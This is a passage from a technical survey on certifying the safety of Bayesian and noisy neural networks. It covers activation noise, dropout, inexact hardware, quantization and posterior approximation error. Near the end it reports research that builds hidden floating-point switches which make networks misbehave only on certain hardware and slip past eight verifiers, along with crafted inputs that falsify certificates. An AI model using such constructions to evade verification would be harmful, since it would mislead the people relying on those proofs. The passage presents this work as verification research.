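$$\zeta^{(k+1)} = W^{(k+1)}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(\zeta^{(k)}) + s\varepsilon^{(k)}\big) + b^{(k+1)}$$

The noise can therefore become an additional set of random inputs to a larger network with no randomness inside it. The only obstacle is that noise intended for a later layer must first pass through the earlier ReLUs, which would erase its negative values. Two units solve this problem, because

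$$\varepsilon = \mathrm{ReLU}(\varepsilon) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-\varepsilon).$$

For $\varepsilon = -1.2$, the two units return 0 and 1.2, and their difference is $-1.2$. Neither output is negative, so further ReLUs leave both unchanged. When the noise reaches the layer where it is used, the next weighted sum recovers $\varepsilon$ by subtracting the second output from the first.

The expanded network computes exactly the same function as the original but can be much larger. An aircraft network with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units would gain 300 random inputs and need 2,100 extra units to carry the noise forward, on top of its original 300 hidden units. Some of this growth is avoidable. The noise from the last hidden layer affects only five outputs, so five correlated Gaussian variables can replace that layer's 50 independent ones.

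The extra units also loosen linear bounds. If $\varepsilon$ lies in $[-3, 3]$, the usual upper bound on $\mathrm{ReLU}(\varepsilon)$ is $(\varepsilon + 3)/2$, and the lower bound on $\mathrm{ReLU}(-\varepsilon)$ is 0. The resulting upper bound on $\mathrm{ReLU}(\varepsilon) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-\varepsilon)$ is 1.5 at $\varepsilon = 0$, where the true difference is 0. A verifier that accepts skip connections, which let a value bypass layers, avoids both the extra units and the looser bound.

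The result is a network whose weights are fixed and whose inputs are partly random. Existing verifiers for random inputs normally treat all the inputs as random, so they compute how often the network fails. To cover every $x$ in $T$, the verifier must keep $x$ as an interval and count a box of noise values only if the output is safe for the whole interval. This gives a lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$ for shared noise, and therefore on the pointwise probability at every $x$ in $T$.

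### Verifiers for random inputs

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, divide the space of random inputs into boxes. Their algorithm, PV, which they first released in 2024, starts with one box and the trivial probability bounds 0 and 1. It then repeats four steps:

1. Select the undecided boxes with the most probability.
2. Use bound propagation to enclose the network's outputs for each box.
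3. If every output is safe, add the box's probability to the lower bound. If every output is unsafe, subtract it from the upper bound.
4. Otherwise, split the box and continue.

The small example with $x \in [0, 1]$ shows how this works for activation noise. The first split separates negative from positive $\varepsilon$. Negative noise gives an output of at most 1, so that half is safe and adds 0.5 to the lower bound. The next splits, at 1 and 2, produce the intervals $[0, 1]$ and $[1, 2]$. Their outputs are at most 1.5 and 2, so they are also safe and add 0.341 and 0.136. The lower bound is now 0.977, the exact answer.

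PV can stop at any time and still return valid bounds. On one of the aircraft networks, it took 10 seconds to show that between 0.17% and 2.92% of inputs violated a safety property. In an hour, it narrowed the range to 1.12–1.75%. Another tool computed the exact figure, 1.43%, but needed almost nine hours. In a separate test of robustness on an aircraft network, PV took 21 seconds per problem on average, compared with 33 minutes reported for an earlier method on better hardware.

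These problems have few random inputs. On a task that predicts income from census data, PV succeeded in under 30 minutes with up to seven inputs but failed to finish within an hour with eight. Splitting boxes along every dimension would be infeasible for a network with hundreds of noise variables.

*BaB-prob* instead splits on whether a ReLU is active or inactive, like the solver of Katz and colleagues. The method then derives linear bounds on the output and calculates the probability that an input satisfies the resulting inequalities. The number of splits depends on the uncertain ReLUs, not directly on the number of inputs.

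The tests asked whether an output stayed correct with probability at least 0.95 under small Gaussian noise, with a limit of two minutes per problem. The table compares PV with the better of two versions of the newer method:

| Network | Random inputs | Solved by PV | Solved by splitting on ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 units | 784 | 33% | 100% |
| MNIST, 10 layers of 1,024 units | 784 | 7% | 57% |
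| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 92% | 48% |

However, the implementation estimates the probabilities in each branch by random sampling, so its answers are not certified bounds. They have a stated confidence, which is above 99.99% for nearly all the problems.

Another improvement is to place the boxes better. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) sample inputs to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. They fit a regression tree to the samples, and each leaf becomes a box. Bound propagation checks every box, so the result remains sound. A "probabilistic hull" is one of these boxes, aligned with the Gaussian distribution so that its probability is easy to calculate.

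On one aircraft network, this method bounded the probability of safety between 0.985 and 1 in 47 seconds. ProbStar, an earlier tool for ReLU networks, took 316 seconds and bounded it between 0.934 and 0.997. Li and colleagues also report that branch and bound did not finish within two hours on any of the nine aircraft networks. But they tested a basic version that always splits the longest side of a box, while the PV experiments used a more effective splitting rule.

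The results were less consistent for a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, where the gap between the lower and upper bounds ranged from 0.08 to 0.65, depending on the network and property. The researchers acknowledge that the number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

All three sets of experiments put the noise on the network's inputs. Noise in every hidden unit would be harder to handle, especially at the levels of 0.5 or 1 that Shridhar and colleagues used, because it would leave many more ReLUs uncertain.

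### Why random weights do not reduce in the same way

A random weight $w$ multiplies an activation $z$, and no finite ReLU network with fixed weights can compute the product $wz$ exactly from $w$ and $z$ as inputs. Such a network is piecewise linear in its inputs, but the product is not. When $w = z$, for example, the product is $w^2$, which finitely many straight pieces cannot match.

Rewriting the weights as noise does not remove the product. If a unit's weights are independent and each has standard deviation $s$, the equivalent noise term is

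$$s\,\varepsilon\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j z_j^2},$$

which still multiplies $\varepsilon$ by a quantity that depends on the activations. The noise in ProbAct avoids this because its size is the same whatever the input.

The first layer is an exception when $T$ contains only one input. The input values are then known constants, so each weighted sum in that layer is linear in the weights. For an MNIST image and a first layer of 128 units, the 100,480 independent Gaussian weights and biases reduce to 128 Gaussian variables. If all the later weights are fixed, a verifier for random inputs can bound the probability that the network classifies the image correctly.

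Later layers have no such shortcut, and the number of random variables is another obstacle. Boetius and colleagues restrict their method to fixed weights partly because networks usually have far more weights than inputs.

### Results for dropout networks

Dropout also multiplies, but its random factor takes only two values, which makes an exact reduction possible. If the weighted sum $t$ never exceeds some number $M$, then

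$$m\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(t - M(1-m)\big).$$

The right-hand side is $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ when $m = 1$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(t - M)$, which is zero, when $m = 0$. Each dropout unit therefore adds one random input of 0 or 1, and the factor $1/(1-p)$ can move into the next layer's weights. But 100 such units have $2^{100}$ possible masks, so splitting on them one at a time is practical only for small networks.

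Berrada and colleagues treated dropout as a distribution over weights, since switching off a unit is equivalent to setting all its outgoing weights to zero. They bounded the averaged prediction with the functional Lagrangian. That method suits dropout better than Gaussian weights because dropout's random factors are bounded, so the posterior does not need clipping.

The task was again to recognize unfamiliar images under attack. The table shows the guaranteed AUC from each method and the AUC under an actual attack:

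| Network | Largest change to a pixel | Bound propagation | Functional Lagrangian | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, digits | 0.01 | 0% | 29.8% | 71.6% |
| LeNet, digits | 0.03 | 0% | 14.1% | 57.6% |
| LeNet, digits | 0.05 | 0% | 3.1% | 44.0% |
| VGG-16, photographs | 0.001 | 0% | 25.6% | 60.9% |
| VGG-32, photographs | 0.001 | 0% | 25.8% | 64.7% |
| VGG-64, photographs | 0.001 | 0% | 29.5% | 67.4% |

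As with wide boxes of weights, bound propagation has to allow for practically impossible cases, including the worst possible dropout mask. Suppose a unit sums 100 activations, each equal to 1, with half of the weights at $0.1$ and half at $-0.1$. With a dropout rate of one half, and kept activations doubled to compensate, the sum has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. But the mask that keeps every positive term and drops every negative one, which has probability $2^{-100}$, gives a sum of 10.

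The functional Lagrangian accounts for the average over masks, but its guaranteed AUC is still below 50%, the level of random guessing, in every row. For VGG-16 on the photographs, the true worst-case AUC could be between about 26% and 61%, so the bounds do not show whether the detector is useful. For LeNet at a change of 0.05, the attack reduces the AUC to 44%, so no tighter proof could certify that detector as better than guessing.

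## Activation functions that are computed inexactly

A chip can return slightly wrong activation values because its circuit only approximates the intended function. The distribution of these errors may be unknown, whereas the designer of an intentionally random activation function knows the distribution of its noise. A proof about the exact function does not automatically cover the chip's approximation.

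### Sources and sizes of the errors

The sigmoid and tanh functions contain exponentials, which take up a lot of chip area. *Implementing Neural Network-Based Equalizers in a Coherent Optical Transmission System* (2022) considers three substitutes that need less: a Taylor series, a piecewise linear function and a lookup table. The simplest design, according to *Hardware Implementation of Hyperbolic Tangent Function using Catmull-Rom Spline Interpolation* (2020), stores a table of values and returns the entry for the nearest input. Since tanh has a slope of at most 1, a table with inputs 1/64 apart is wrong by at most 1/128, or about 0.008. Joining the entries with straight lines reduces the maximum error to about 0.00002, before any rounding.

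Published designs for tanh vary widely in accuracy. *Comparative Analysis of Polynomial and Rational Approximations of Hyperbolic Tangent Function* (2020) compares six designs with 15-bit outputs, whose largest errors lie between 0.00003 and 0.00005. *Accurate and Efficient Hyperbolic Tangent Activation Function on FPGA* (2016) lists four older circuits with largest errors between 0.018 and 0.021. The least accurate needs only 161 logic gates, so errors of this size are realistic for very small circuits.

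Low-precision arithmetic adds rounding errors. A chip that keeps four binary digits after the point and discards the rest can be wrong by up to 1/16, or 0.0625. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, each operation normally has a relative error of at most $2^{-24}$, or about 0.00000006. A ReLU adds no rounding error, but the weighted sum that enters it already contains some.

Analog chips compute with physical quantities such as electric charge or light. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, lists their imperfections, including saturation, leakage, interference between circuits and noise. These imperfections differ from device to device and change over time, for example with temperature.

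Faults can cause much larger errors than these. A unit stuck at its maximum output may be wrong by the function's whole range, so a proof that allows only small errors does not cover this fault.

### The activation band

One way to cover inexact activations is to assume only that the error never exceeds some number $\delta$. For a weighted sum $t$, the device may return any value in the activation band

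$$[\sigma(t) - \delta,\ \sigma(t) + \delta].$$

The error may differ between units and between inputs, and it may be random or systematic. The band has to hold for every sum that can occur. If a device cuts off ReLU outputs at 7, for example, the error grows without limit as the sum rises above 7. The verifier then has to prove that no sum exceeds 7, or use the cut-off function as $\sigma$.

Interval propagation needs only a small change. If $\sigma$ never decreases and $t$ lies in $[l, u]$, the output lies in

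$$[\sigma(l) - \delta,\ \sigma(u) + \delta].$$

If tanh is computed with an error of at most $\delta = 0.01$, its output interval for $t \in [0.5, 1]$ grows from $[0.462, 0.762]$ to $[0.452, 0.772]$. Linear bound propagation lowers the lower line and raises the upper line by $\delta$ each.

The band can also cover errors in the weighted sum. If the sum is wrong by at most $\eta$ and the slope of $\sigma$ never exceeds 1, that error changes the output by at most $\eta$. A band of half-width $\delta + \eta$ around the ideal value then covers both errors.

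### Where verifiers assume the exact function

Many verifiers rely on properties that the deployed activation function may not have. In *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity*, Meyer (2021) notes that most verifiers handle only piecewise linear functions such as ReLU, and a few also handle S-shaped ones such as tanh. Some tools described as handling general functions implicitly require them to be monotone.

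A verifier that evaluates an activation function only at the endpoints of an interval can miss its minimum. For example, the Sigmoid Linear Unit (SiLU), $t/(1+e^{-t})$, is $-0.238$ at $-2$ and $0$ at $0$, but falls to $-0.278$ in between. The output of a noisy or faulty circuit can also dip between the endpoints, even if the ideal function is monotone. The modified interval step is still sound because it evaluates the ideal function and adds $\delta$ afterwards.

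Solvers for ReLU networks use the fact that an inactive unit returns exactly zero, so its outgoing weights have no effect. If the computed activation is only known to lie within $\delta$ of the exact ReLU, an inactive unit can return any value from $-\delta$ to $\delta$, including negative values that an exact ReLU never returns, and its outgoing weights then matter.

Moving the error into the next layer's biases avoids these problems. Let $e_j$ be the error of unit $j$. Unit $i$ in the next layer then receives an additional term, which satisfies

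$$\Big|\sum_j W_{ij}e_j\Big| \le \delta \sum_j \max\big(|W^L_{ij}|, |W^U_{ij}|\big).$$

Widening each bias interval by the right-hand side covers every error in the band. A verifier that accepts interval biases can therefore keep using the ideal activation function. The widening loses some precision because it doesn't account for the same error $e_j$ reaching every unit in the next layer.

### A joint guarantee over weights and activations

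A BNN on inexact hardware has random weights and bounded activation errors. Let $f^{w,e}(x)$ be the output with weights $w$ and errors $e = (e_1, \dots, e_N)$, one for each of the $N$ units. The joint guarantee is a lower bound on

$$P^{\delta}_{\text{safe}}(T,S) = \mathrm{Prob}_w\big(f^{w,e}(x) \in S \ \text{ for every } x \in T \text{ and every } e \in [-\delta, \delta]^N\big).$$

This is the probability of drawing weights that are safe for every input in $T$ and every activation in the band. The worst error may depend on both the weights and the input. This probability cannot exceed $P_{\text{safe}}$, because $e = 0$ is one of the permitted errors.

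The safe-box algorithm for BNNs can compute such a bound if it uses the modified activation step to test each weight box. If it widens the bias intervals instead, it must use the wider intervals only for the safety check and compute the probability from the original box, because the hardware errors do not add posterior probability.

The earlier network with two weights, $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1))$, shows the effect of $\delta = 0.01$. An output is safe if it is at most 1. The box $[-3, 1]^2$ is no longer safe, because the inner unit can return 1.01 and the outer unit 1.02. Lowering both upper limits to 0.99 restores the proof:

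$$(0.99 + 0.01) \times 0.99 + 0.01 = 1.$$

The other two boxes, which cover cases where one weight is negative, have enough slack to expand and fill the gap. The certified bound falls only from 0.862 to 0.861.

The weight-box bounds on the averaged prediction also hold for activation functions within the band if the worst case for each box includes the activation errors. The BNN methods of Wicker, Batten, Adams and their respective colleagues assume exact activations, so their published bounds do not account for these errors.

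### Worst-case errors and random errors

The band can be too pessimistic for wide layers. Suppose an output adds up 100 hidden units, each multiplied by a weight of size 0.1, and the ideal output is 0.08 above the safety threshold. With $\delta = 0.01$, the errors can shift the output by

$$100 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.1.$$

The shift can reach 0.1, which exceeds the margin of 0.08, so the proof fails. It reaches 0.1 only if every unit has the largest possible error in the most harmful direction.

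If the errors are instead independent, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01, they partly cancel. The standard deviation of the total shift is

$$\sqrt{100} \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.01,$$

so the margin is eight standard deviations. If the errors also stay within the band, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of crossing the threshold to $e^{-32}$, or about $10^{-14}$, for a single prediction.

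This conclusion depends heavily on the errors being independent. If all the weights have the same sign and each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the shift rises from 0.01 to 0.033. With Gaussian errors, the output then has about a 0.8% chance of crossing the threshold.

To justify the weaker assumption, engineers would have to measure many units at the same time, on several chips and across the full range of inputs and temperatures. Repeated measurements of the same unit at the same input can separate random noise from a fixed error. The average error should be close to zero at every input, not just when averaged over all inputs, and errors in different units should be uncorrelated. Engineers would also have to repeat the measurements as the chips age.

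Digital approximations generally fail this test. A lookup table has the same error every time it receives the same input, so units with equal sums have equal errors. Rounding down always shifts values in the same direction. With four binary digits after the point, the average error is about half a step, or 0.031. In the example with 100 units, this shifts the output by 0.31 if all the weights have the same sign. For such hardware, a verifier should use the band or model the specific approximation the hardware computes.

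### Networks with interval weights

*Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters* (Meyer, 2023) bounds the outputs of networks whose inputs, weights and biases all lie in intervals. Meyer presents this problem as new, although the 2020 BNN algorithm had already propagated weight boxes and input sets together. The main contribution is a method that works for any Lipschitz-continuous activation function, meaning one whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input.

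The method, mixed monotonicity, uses bounds on derivatives. If an output always rises with a variable, its minimum and maximum occur at the ends of that variable's range. If the derivative can have either sign, the method uses the midpoint of the derivative's range to choose the endpoints, then adds a correction for slopes in the other direction.

Take the product $y = wx$ with $w \in [1, 2]$ and $x \in [-1, 2]$. The derivative with respect to $x$ is $w$, which is always positive. The derivative with respect to $w$ is $x$, which is mostly positive but can fall to $-1$. The method therefore treats $y$ as rising with both variables and adds a correction of 1, the steepest opposite slope multiplied by the width of the interval for $w$:

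$$1 \times (-1) - 1 = -2, \qquad 2 \times 2 + 1 = 5.$$

The true range is $[-2, 4]$. Simple interval multiplication would give this range exactly, but mixed monotonicity can treat several layers as a single function and so track some of the dependence between them.

Meyer's algorithm works through the network one layer at a time:

1. Bound the weighted sums in the layer and the derivative of its activation function.
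2. For every possible starting layer, bound the derivatives of the partial network that ends at the current layer.
3. Apply mixed monotonicity to each of these partial networks.
4. Intersect the resulting intervals and pass the intersection to the next layer.

Intersecting the intervals is sound because each one contains all the possible outputs. The implementation requires the points where the activation function's derivative reaches its minimum and maximum. It accepts most common functions, including SiLU.

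For comparison, Meyer extended error-based symbolic interval propagation (ESIP), a method for networks with fixed weights. ESIP carries one formula through the network, using the lower linear bound of each activation, and records the gaps to the upper bounds in a separate matrix. With uncertain weights, the formula contains products of weights from different layers, so the number of terms grows exponentially with depth. Meyer leaves a formal proof that the extension is sound to future work.

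Meyer tested both methods on random ReLU networks with 20 units per layer and interval limits between $-1$ and $1$. The table shows averages over ten networks, and a smaller width means a tighter bound.

| Layers | Width, mixed monotonicity | Time | Width, ESIP | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.2 | 0.067 s | 21.2 | 0.79 s |
| 2 | 201 | 0.25 s | 263 | 368 s |
| 3 | 2,144 | 0.64 s | Out of memory | – |
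| 6 | 2.9 million | 4.2 s | Out of memory | – |
| 10 | 44 billion | 18 s | Out of memory | – |

Mixed monotonicity was faster and gave bounds that were at least as tight, but they widened about tenfold with each layer. The random intervals were much wider than the weight boxes of the BNNs discussed earlier, so these bound widths do not predict how the method would perform on those networks.

Meyer's results concern intervals and assign no probabilities to weights, so they are not about BNNs, but the method could serve as the safety check for a weight box. It assumes that the activation function is known exactly. A lookup table is not Lipschitz-continuous because it has jumps, but widening the bias intervals as described above would let the method cover it.

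### Errors in the stored weights

Hardware can also alter the weights, for example by rounding them or through bit flips in memory. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, bound the effect on the margin, which is the difference between two class scores. If each weight in the final layer changes by at most $\epsilon$, the margin changes by at most

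$$2\epsilon\,\|z\|_1,$$

where $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the final hidden layer's absolute outputs. With 100 hidden units that each return 0.5, a change of 0.001 in every weight can shift the margin by 0.1.

When weights in an earlier layer change, the effect passes through all the later layers. Each later hidden layer can multiply it by at most $R$, the largest sum of absolute weights entering any unit in that layer. The final factor is the sum of the absolute differences between the two classes' output weights. Tsai and colleagues assume non-negative, monotone activation functions with a slope of at most 1, so the activations cannot enlarge the effect. Their bound applies to one input at a time and to a network with fixed weights.

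Activation errors spread similarly, but every layer adds a new one. If a unit's weighted sum is wrong by at most $d$, its output is wrong by at most $d + \delta$, and the sums in the next layer are wrong by at most $R(d + \delta)$. In the example with 100 weights of size 0.1, $R$ is 10. With $\delta = 0.01$, the error in the network's output is at most 0.1 for one hidden layer, 1.1 for two and 11.1 for three.

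*Robustness of Neural Networks to Parameter Quantization* (Murthy, Das and Islam, 2019) uses an automated solver to measure how rounding the weights can change a network's confidence in its classes. The paper's networks were more robust with ReLUs than with linear activations. This work also covers only fixed weights.

If storing a BNN's weights changes each one by at most $\epsilon$, every draw that lies at least $\epsilon$ inside a safe weight box remains safe. For 100,000 independent Gaussian weights, a box of ±4.9 standard deviations contains 91% of the probability. Allowing for storage errors of up to 0.1 standard deviations reduces this to 85%.

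Storage errors matter much more when posteriors are very narrow. If 8-bit storage divides the range from $-1$ to $1$ into 256 steps, rounding can move a weight by about 0.004. Several of the MNIST BNNs discussed earlier have weights with standard deviations of around 0.00001, so the rounding error could be almost 400 standard deviations. Nearly all draws of a weight would be stored as the same number, so the deployed system would no longer have the weight distribution that the proof describes.

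### Proofs that failed after deployment

In several known cases, a network with fixed weights violated a property that a verifier had reported as proved. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier, on MNIST and CIFAR10 networks. They darkened each image until the verifier could only just prove it robust. They then took the input closest to violating the property and made tiny random changes to it until rounding errors altered the classification.

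The search covered 64 images, each with five ways of computing a convolution, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The Winograd algorithm, the fastest of the five, has larger rounding errors and accounted for 32 of the successes.

This attack did not work on CROWN, an incomplete verifier based on linear bounds, because CROWN's bounds happened to be too loose to prove any of the darkened MNIST images robust. But Jia and Rinard also built a network by hand for which CROWN gave a false proof.

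A certifier can give false guarantees even if it makes no rounding errors itself. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines a formally verified certifier that computes in exact arithmetic. The certifier multiplies the permitted input change by an upper bound on the network's sensitivity, and certifies an image if the margin is larger than the result. For ordinary networks, Murray found false certificates only for input changes of about 0.000002 or less, and no certified test image failed at the usual limits on input change.

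Murray then added a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted its effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, but in 32-bit arithmetic they leave large rounding errors. The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier approved 9,549 test images. For 24 of them, an attack found a nearby image that the network classified differently. For the corresponding CIFAR-10 network, the attack refuted 7.9% of the certificates.

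Murray's repaired method also bounds the rounding error and requires the margin to exceed the sum of both effects. On the original MNIST network, the share of images both correctly classified and certified fell only from 95.40% to 95.17%. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 35.95% to 16.96%, although additional high-precision measurements raised it to 27.52%. The theory excludes sigmoid and tanh because computing them introduces rounding.

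The order of additions also matters. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, describe a unit that adds 512 ones, a huge number $\omega$ and then $-\omega$. The result is 512 in this order, but 0 if the computer starts with $\omega$, because each 1 is then too small to change the total. They used such units to build hidden switches that activate harmful behaviour only on certain hardware or software. One network's accuracy was 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic.

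Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, and every configuration missed the switch that responds to precision and the hardest switch that responds to the order of additions. None of the eight deployment environments they tried activated this second switch, but they argue that a verifier should still detect it because listing every order that a complex system might use is very hard. If the order is fixed and known, bound propagation that follows the same order and precision is sound.

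Quantized networks, which use only a few bits per number, differ even more from the ideal. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) explains that proofs about a real-valued network provide no guarantee for its quantized version. Quantization turns the ReLU into a staircase with many small steps, which makes linear programming methods extremely inefficient.

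They also prove that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, which most researchers believe makes it harder than verifying real-valued ones. But their proof uses numbers with exponentially many bits, so it does not show that verifying 8-bit networks is this hard. Anyone can quickly check a proposed failure of an 8-bit network by running the network.

Lechner (2022), in *Learning Verifiable Representations*, reports how often the ideal and quantized versions of a small MNIST network disagreed. The test covered 244 images:

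| Bits per number | Only the ideal network is robust | Only the quantized network is robust |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Networks were usually more robust with more bits, but Lechner constructs one that is robust at a low and a high precision yet vulnerable in between. A proof of robustness at one precision therefore does not guarantee robustness at a higher one.

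None of these experiments used BNNs, but networks sampled from a BNN can fail in the same ways. The risk is most direct for HMC, because a tester who runs an existing verifier on each sample inherits that verifier's errors.

### Bayesian networks on analog hardware

Some designers generate the random weights of a BNN from a device's noise, but the shape of the noise distribution is difficult to control. In *Analog Bayesian neural networks are insensitive to the shape of the weight distribution*, Patel, Xiao and colleagues (2025) simulated BNNs using three weight distributions with the same means and variances: a Gaussian, one modelled on the noise of a magnetic memory device, and one with two separate peaks.

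The predictions became more similar as the layers got wider, because sums of many independent terms tend towards a Gaussian distribution. The three versions gave nearly identical predictions in a regression task and in estimating people's ages from photographs. Patel and colleagues conclude that device designers need to control the mean and variance of the noise but not its shape. They had not yet confirmed this on physical hardware, and narrow, deep networks remain to be tested.

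A certified bound can still depend on the shape of a weight's distribution. A box of ±0.9 standard deviations around the mean contains 63% of a Gaussian weight's probability, but none of the probability of a weight that is always exactly one standard deviation from its mean. The device noise in this study has a limited range, so a finite box can contain all of it, unlike Gaussian noise. The box probabilities therefore have to be calculated from the device's actual distribution.

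*Stochastic Spiking Neuron Based SNN Can be Inherently Bayesian* (Zheng, Liu and Yang, 2026) also puts randomness in the neurons. The network's neurons communicate through brief pulses, and noisy magnetic devices make the threshold for a pulse random. The reported results measure average performance and are not certified bounds. With 8-bit precision, the network reached 99.16% accuracy on MNIST and 94.84% on CIFAR10. It tolerated noise in the weights much better than a standard pulse-based network, and a hardware test showed no visible loss of accuracy or calibration.

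Klein used fluctuations of light to supply a BNN's randomness and included a model of the optical hardware in training. In related work on ordinary networks, training with added noise was the most effective protection against analog errors, but only if the noise matched that of the deployed device. Temperature changes make this match hard to maintain, so Klein also varied the strength of the noise during training, which kept performance more stable.

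The same drift would affect a certified bound for an analog BNN because it changes the weight distribution. If the device's noise becomes 10% stronger, the storage example's box of ±4.9 standard deviations covers only ±4.45 of the new standard deviations, and the probability that the weights fall inside it drops from 91% to 43%.

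## Whether the weight distribution can be trusted

Every certified bound described so far applies to the weight distribution given to the verifier, which is usually an approximate posterior $q$, not the exact posterior $p$.

As with recalibration, the difference matters less for a classifier or controller that draws its weights from $q$, because a proof about $q$ then applies to the system that runs. It matters more when the distribution has to represent what the data leave uncertain, as in a dynamics model.

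### How an error in the distribution carries over

Let $H$ again be the set of weight vectors that meet the specification, so that $P_{\text{safe}}$ equals $q(H)$ under the approximate posterior and $p(H)$ under the exact one. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single set:

$$d_{\text{TV}}(p, q) = \sup_A |p(A) - q(A)|$$

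Since $H$ is one of these sets, the two safe probabilities cannot differ by more than this distance. Pinsker's inequality then limits the distance in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the quantity that variational inference tries to minimize:

$$|p(H) - q(H)| \le d_{\text{TV}}(p, q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac12\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)}$$

With a divergence of 0.02, the result can change by at most 0.1, so a certified 0.98 under $q$ guarantees at least 0.88 under $p$. If the divergence is 2, the right-hand side is 1 and the bound gives no guarantee.

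The same limit applies to averaged class probabilities, because they lie between 0 and 1. If the correct class is proved to have an average probability of at least 0.63 under $q$, a distance of 0.1 still leaves at least 0.53, which is enough for a correct decision. The mean output in regression has no such limit, because the outputs are unbounded.

The divergence can easily exceed 2. If the weights are independent under both distributions, their divergences add. A Gaussian with the right mean but half the right standard deviation contributes 0.32, so seven such weights bring the total above 2. To keep the total at 0.02 for 100,000 weights, every standard deviation would have to be correct to within about 0.045%, even if all the means were exact.

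The divergence of $q$ from the true posterior is also rarely known for a real network. It equals $\log p(\mathcal{D})$ minus the evidence lower bound, and computing $\log p(\mathcal{D})$ requires the same intractable integral that made the approximation necessary. A rising lower bound shows that the divergence is shrinking, but not how large it still is.

Even a known divergence between $q$ and the exact posterior may not show how wrong $P_{\text{safe}}$ is. In a network with two hidden units, swapping the units and their weights leaves the function unchanged. With the usual priors, the exact posterior therefore contains two equally likely copies of every solution. Suppose the copies do not overlap and $q$ matches one of them perfectly. The divergence is then $\ln 2$, or 0.69, and the total variation distance is 0.5, yet $P_{\text{safe}}$ is exactly right. If the missing half instead contained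 different networks, all of them unsafe, the divergence and the distance would be the same, but $P_{\text{safe}}$ could be wrong by 0.5.

With 128 hidden units there are $128!$ copies, and a $q$ that covers only one of them has a divergence of at least 496. Comparing distributions of functions instead of weights would remove this problem, but the distance between those distributions is even harder to compute.

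### How variational inference can overstate safety

Variational inference penalizes $q$ heavily for placing probability where $p$ has almost none, but only lightly for leaving out regions where $p$ has some. It therefore tends to produce a $q$ that is too narrow.

Suppose two weights each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the exact posterior, with a correlation of 0.9. The best approximation with independent Gaussians gives each weight a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-0.9^2} = 0.44$. If a network is safe when $w_1 + w_2$ lies between $-2$ and $2$, then $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.999 under the approximation but only 0.695 under the exact posterior. Further training would not help, because no other pair of independent Gaussians fits better. The remaining divergence from the exact posterior is 0.83, even with only two weights.

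With a correlation of $-0.9$, the certified value is instead slightly too low, because the sum varies less under the exact posterior than under the approximation.

Overconfidence of this kind may lie behind the higher reach-avoid bound from variational inference and the very narrow posteriors of several MNIST test networks.

### Comparisons with HMC

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) provides an unusually thorough reference for such comparisons. The team ran HMC on a 20-layer classifier for CIFAR-10 using 512 specialized processors, with about 70,000 gradient steps per sample, and kept 720 samples from three chains. The run took as much computation as 60 million ordinary training passes through the data.

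They then compared the predictions of methods that need less computation with this reference, on normal test images and on images with 16 kinds of corruption. The distance in the table is the total variation distance between the predicted class probabilities, averaged over the images. The first row compares one HMC chain with the other two.

| Method | Accuracy, normal | Distance from HMC, normal | Accuracy, corrupted | Distance from HMC, corrupted |
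|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 0.133 |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 0.136 | 75.4% | 0.245 |
| 50 separately trained networks | 88.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 0.220 |
| Closest method that samples with small batches of data | 89.6% | 0.099 | 76.4% | 0.194 |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 0.190 | 71.0% | 0.334 |

Variational inference matched HMC less closely than the set of separately trained networks did, even though many researchers do not regard such a set as a Bayesian method. On corrupted images, variational inference chose the same class as HMC only 75% of the time.

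These distances compare predictions, but two weight distributions are always at least as far apart in total variation as the predictions they produce. So if the HMC samples represent the exact posterior well, the variational weight distribution is at least about 0.245 from the exact posterior, and total variation cannot be used to guarantee an error in $P_{\text{safe}}$ of at most 0.1 for this network.

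The shape of the posterior partly explains the gap. In two-dimensional slices through weight space, samples from a single HMC chain fell into several high-probability regions that looked separate. A single Gaussian can cover only one such region.

Although HMC's inference is more faithful, it was the least accurate method on corrupted images, slightly behind even a single ordinary network. Replacing variational inference with HMC to get a more trustworthy certificate may therefore produce a less accurate classifier when the inputs change.

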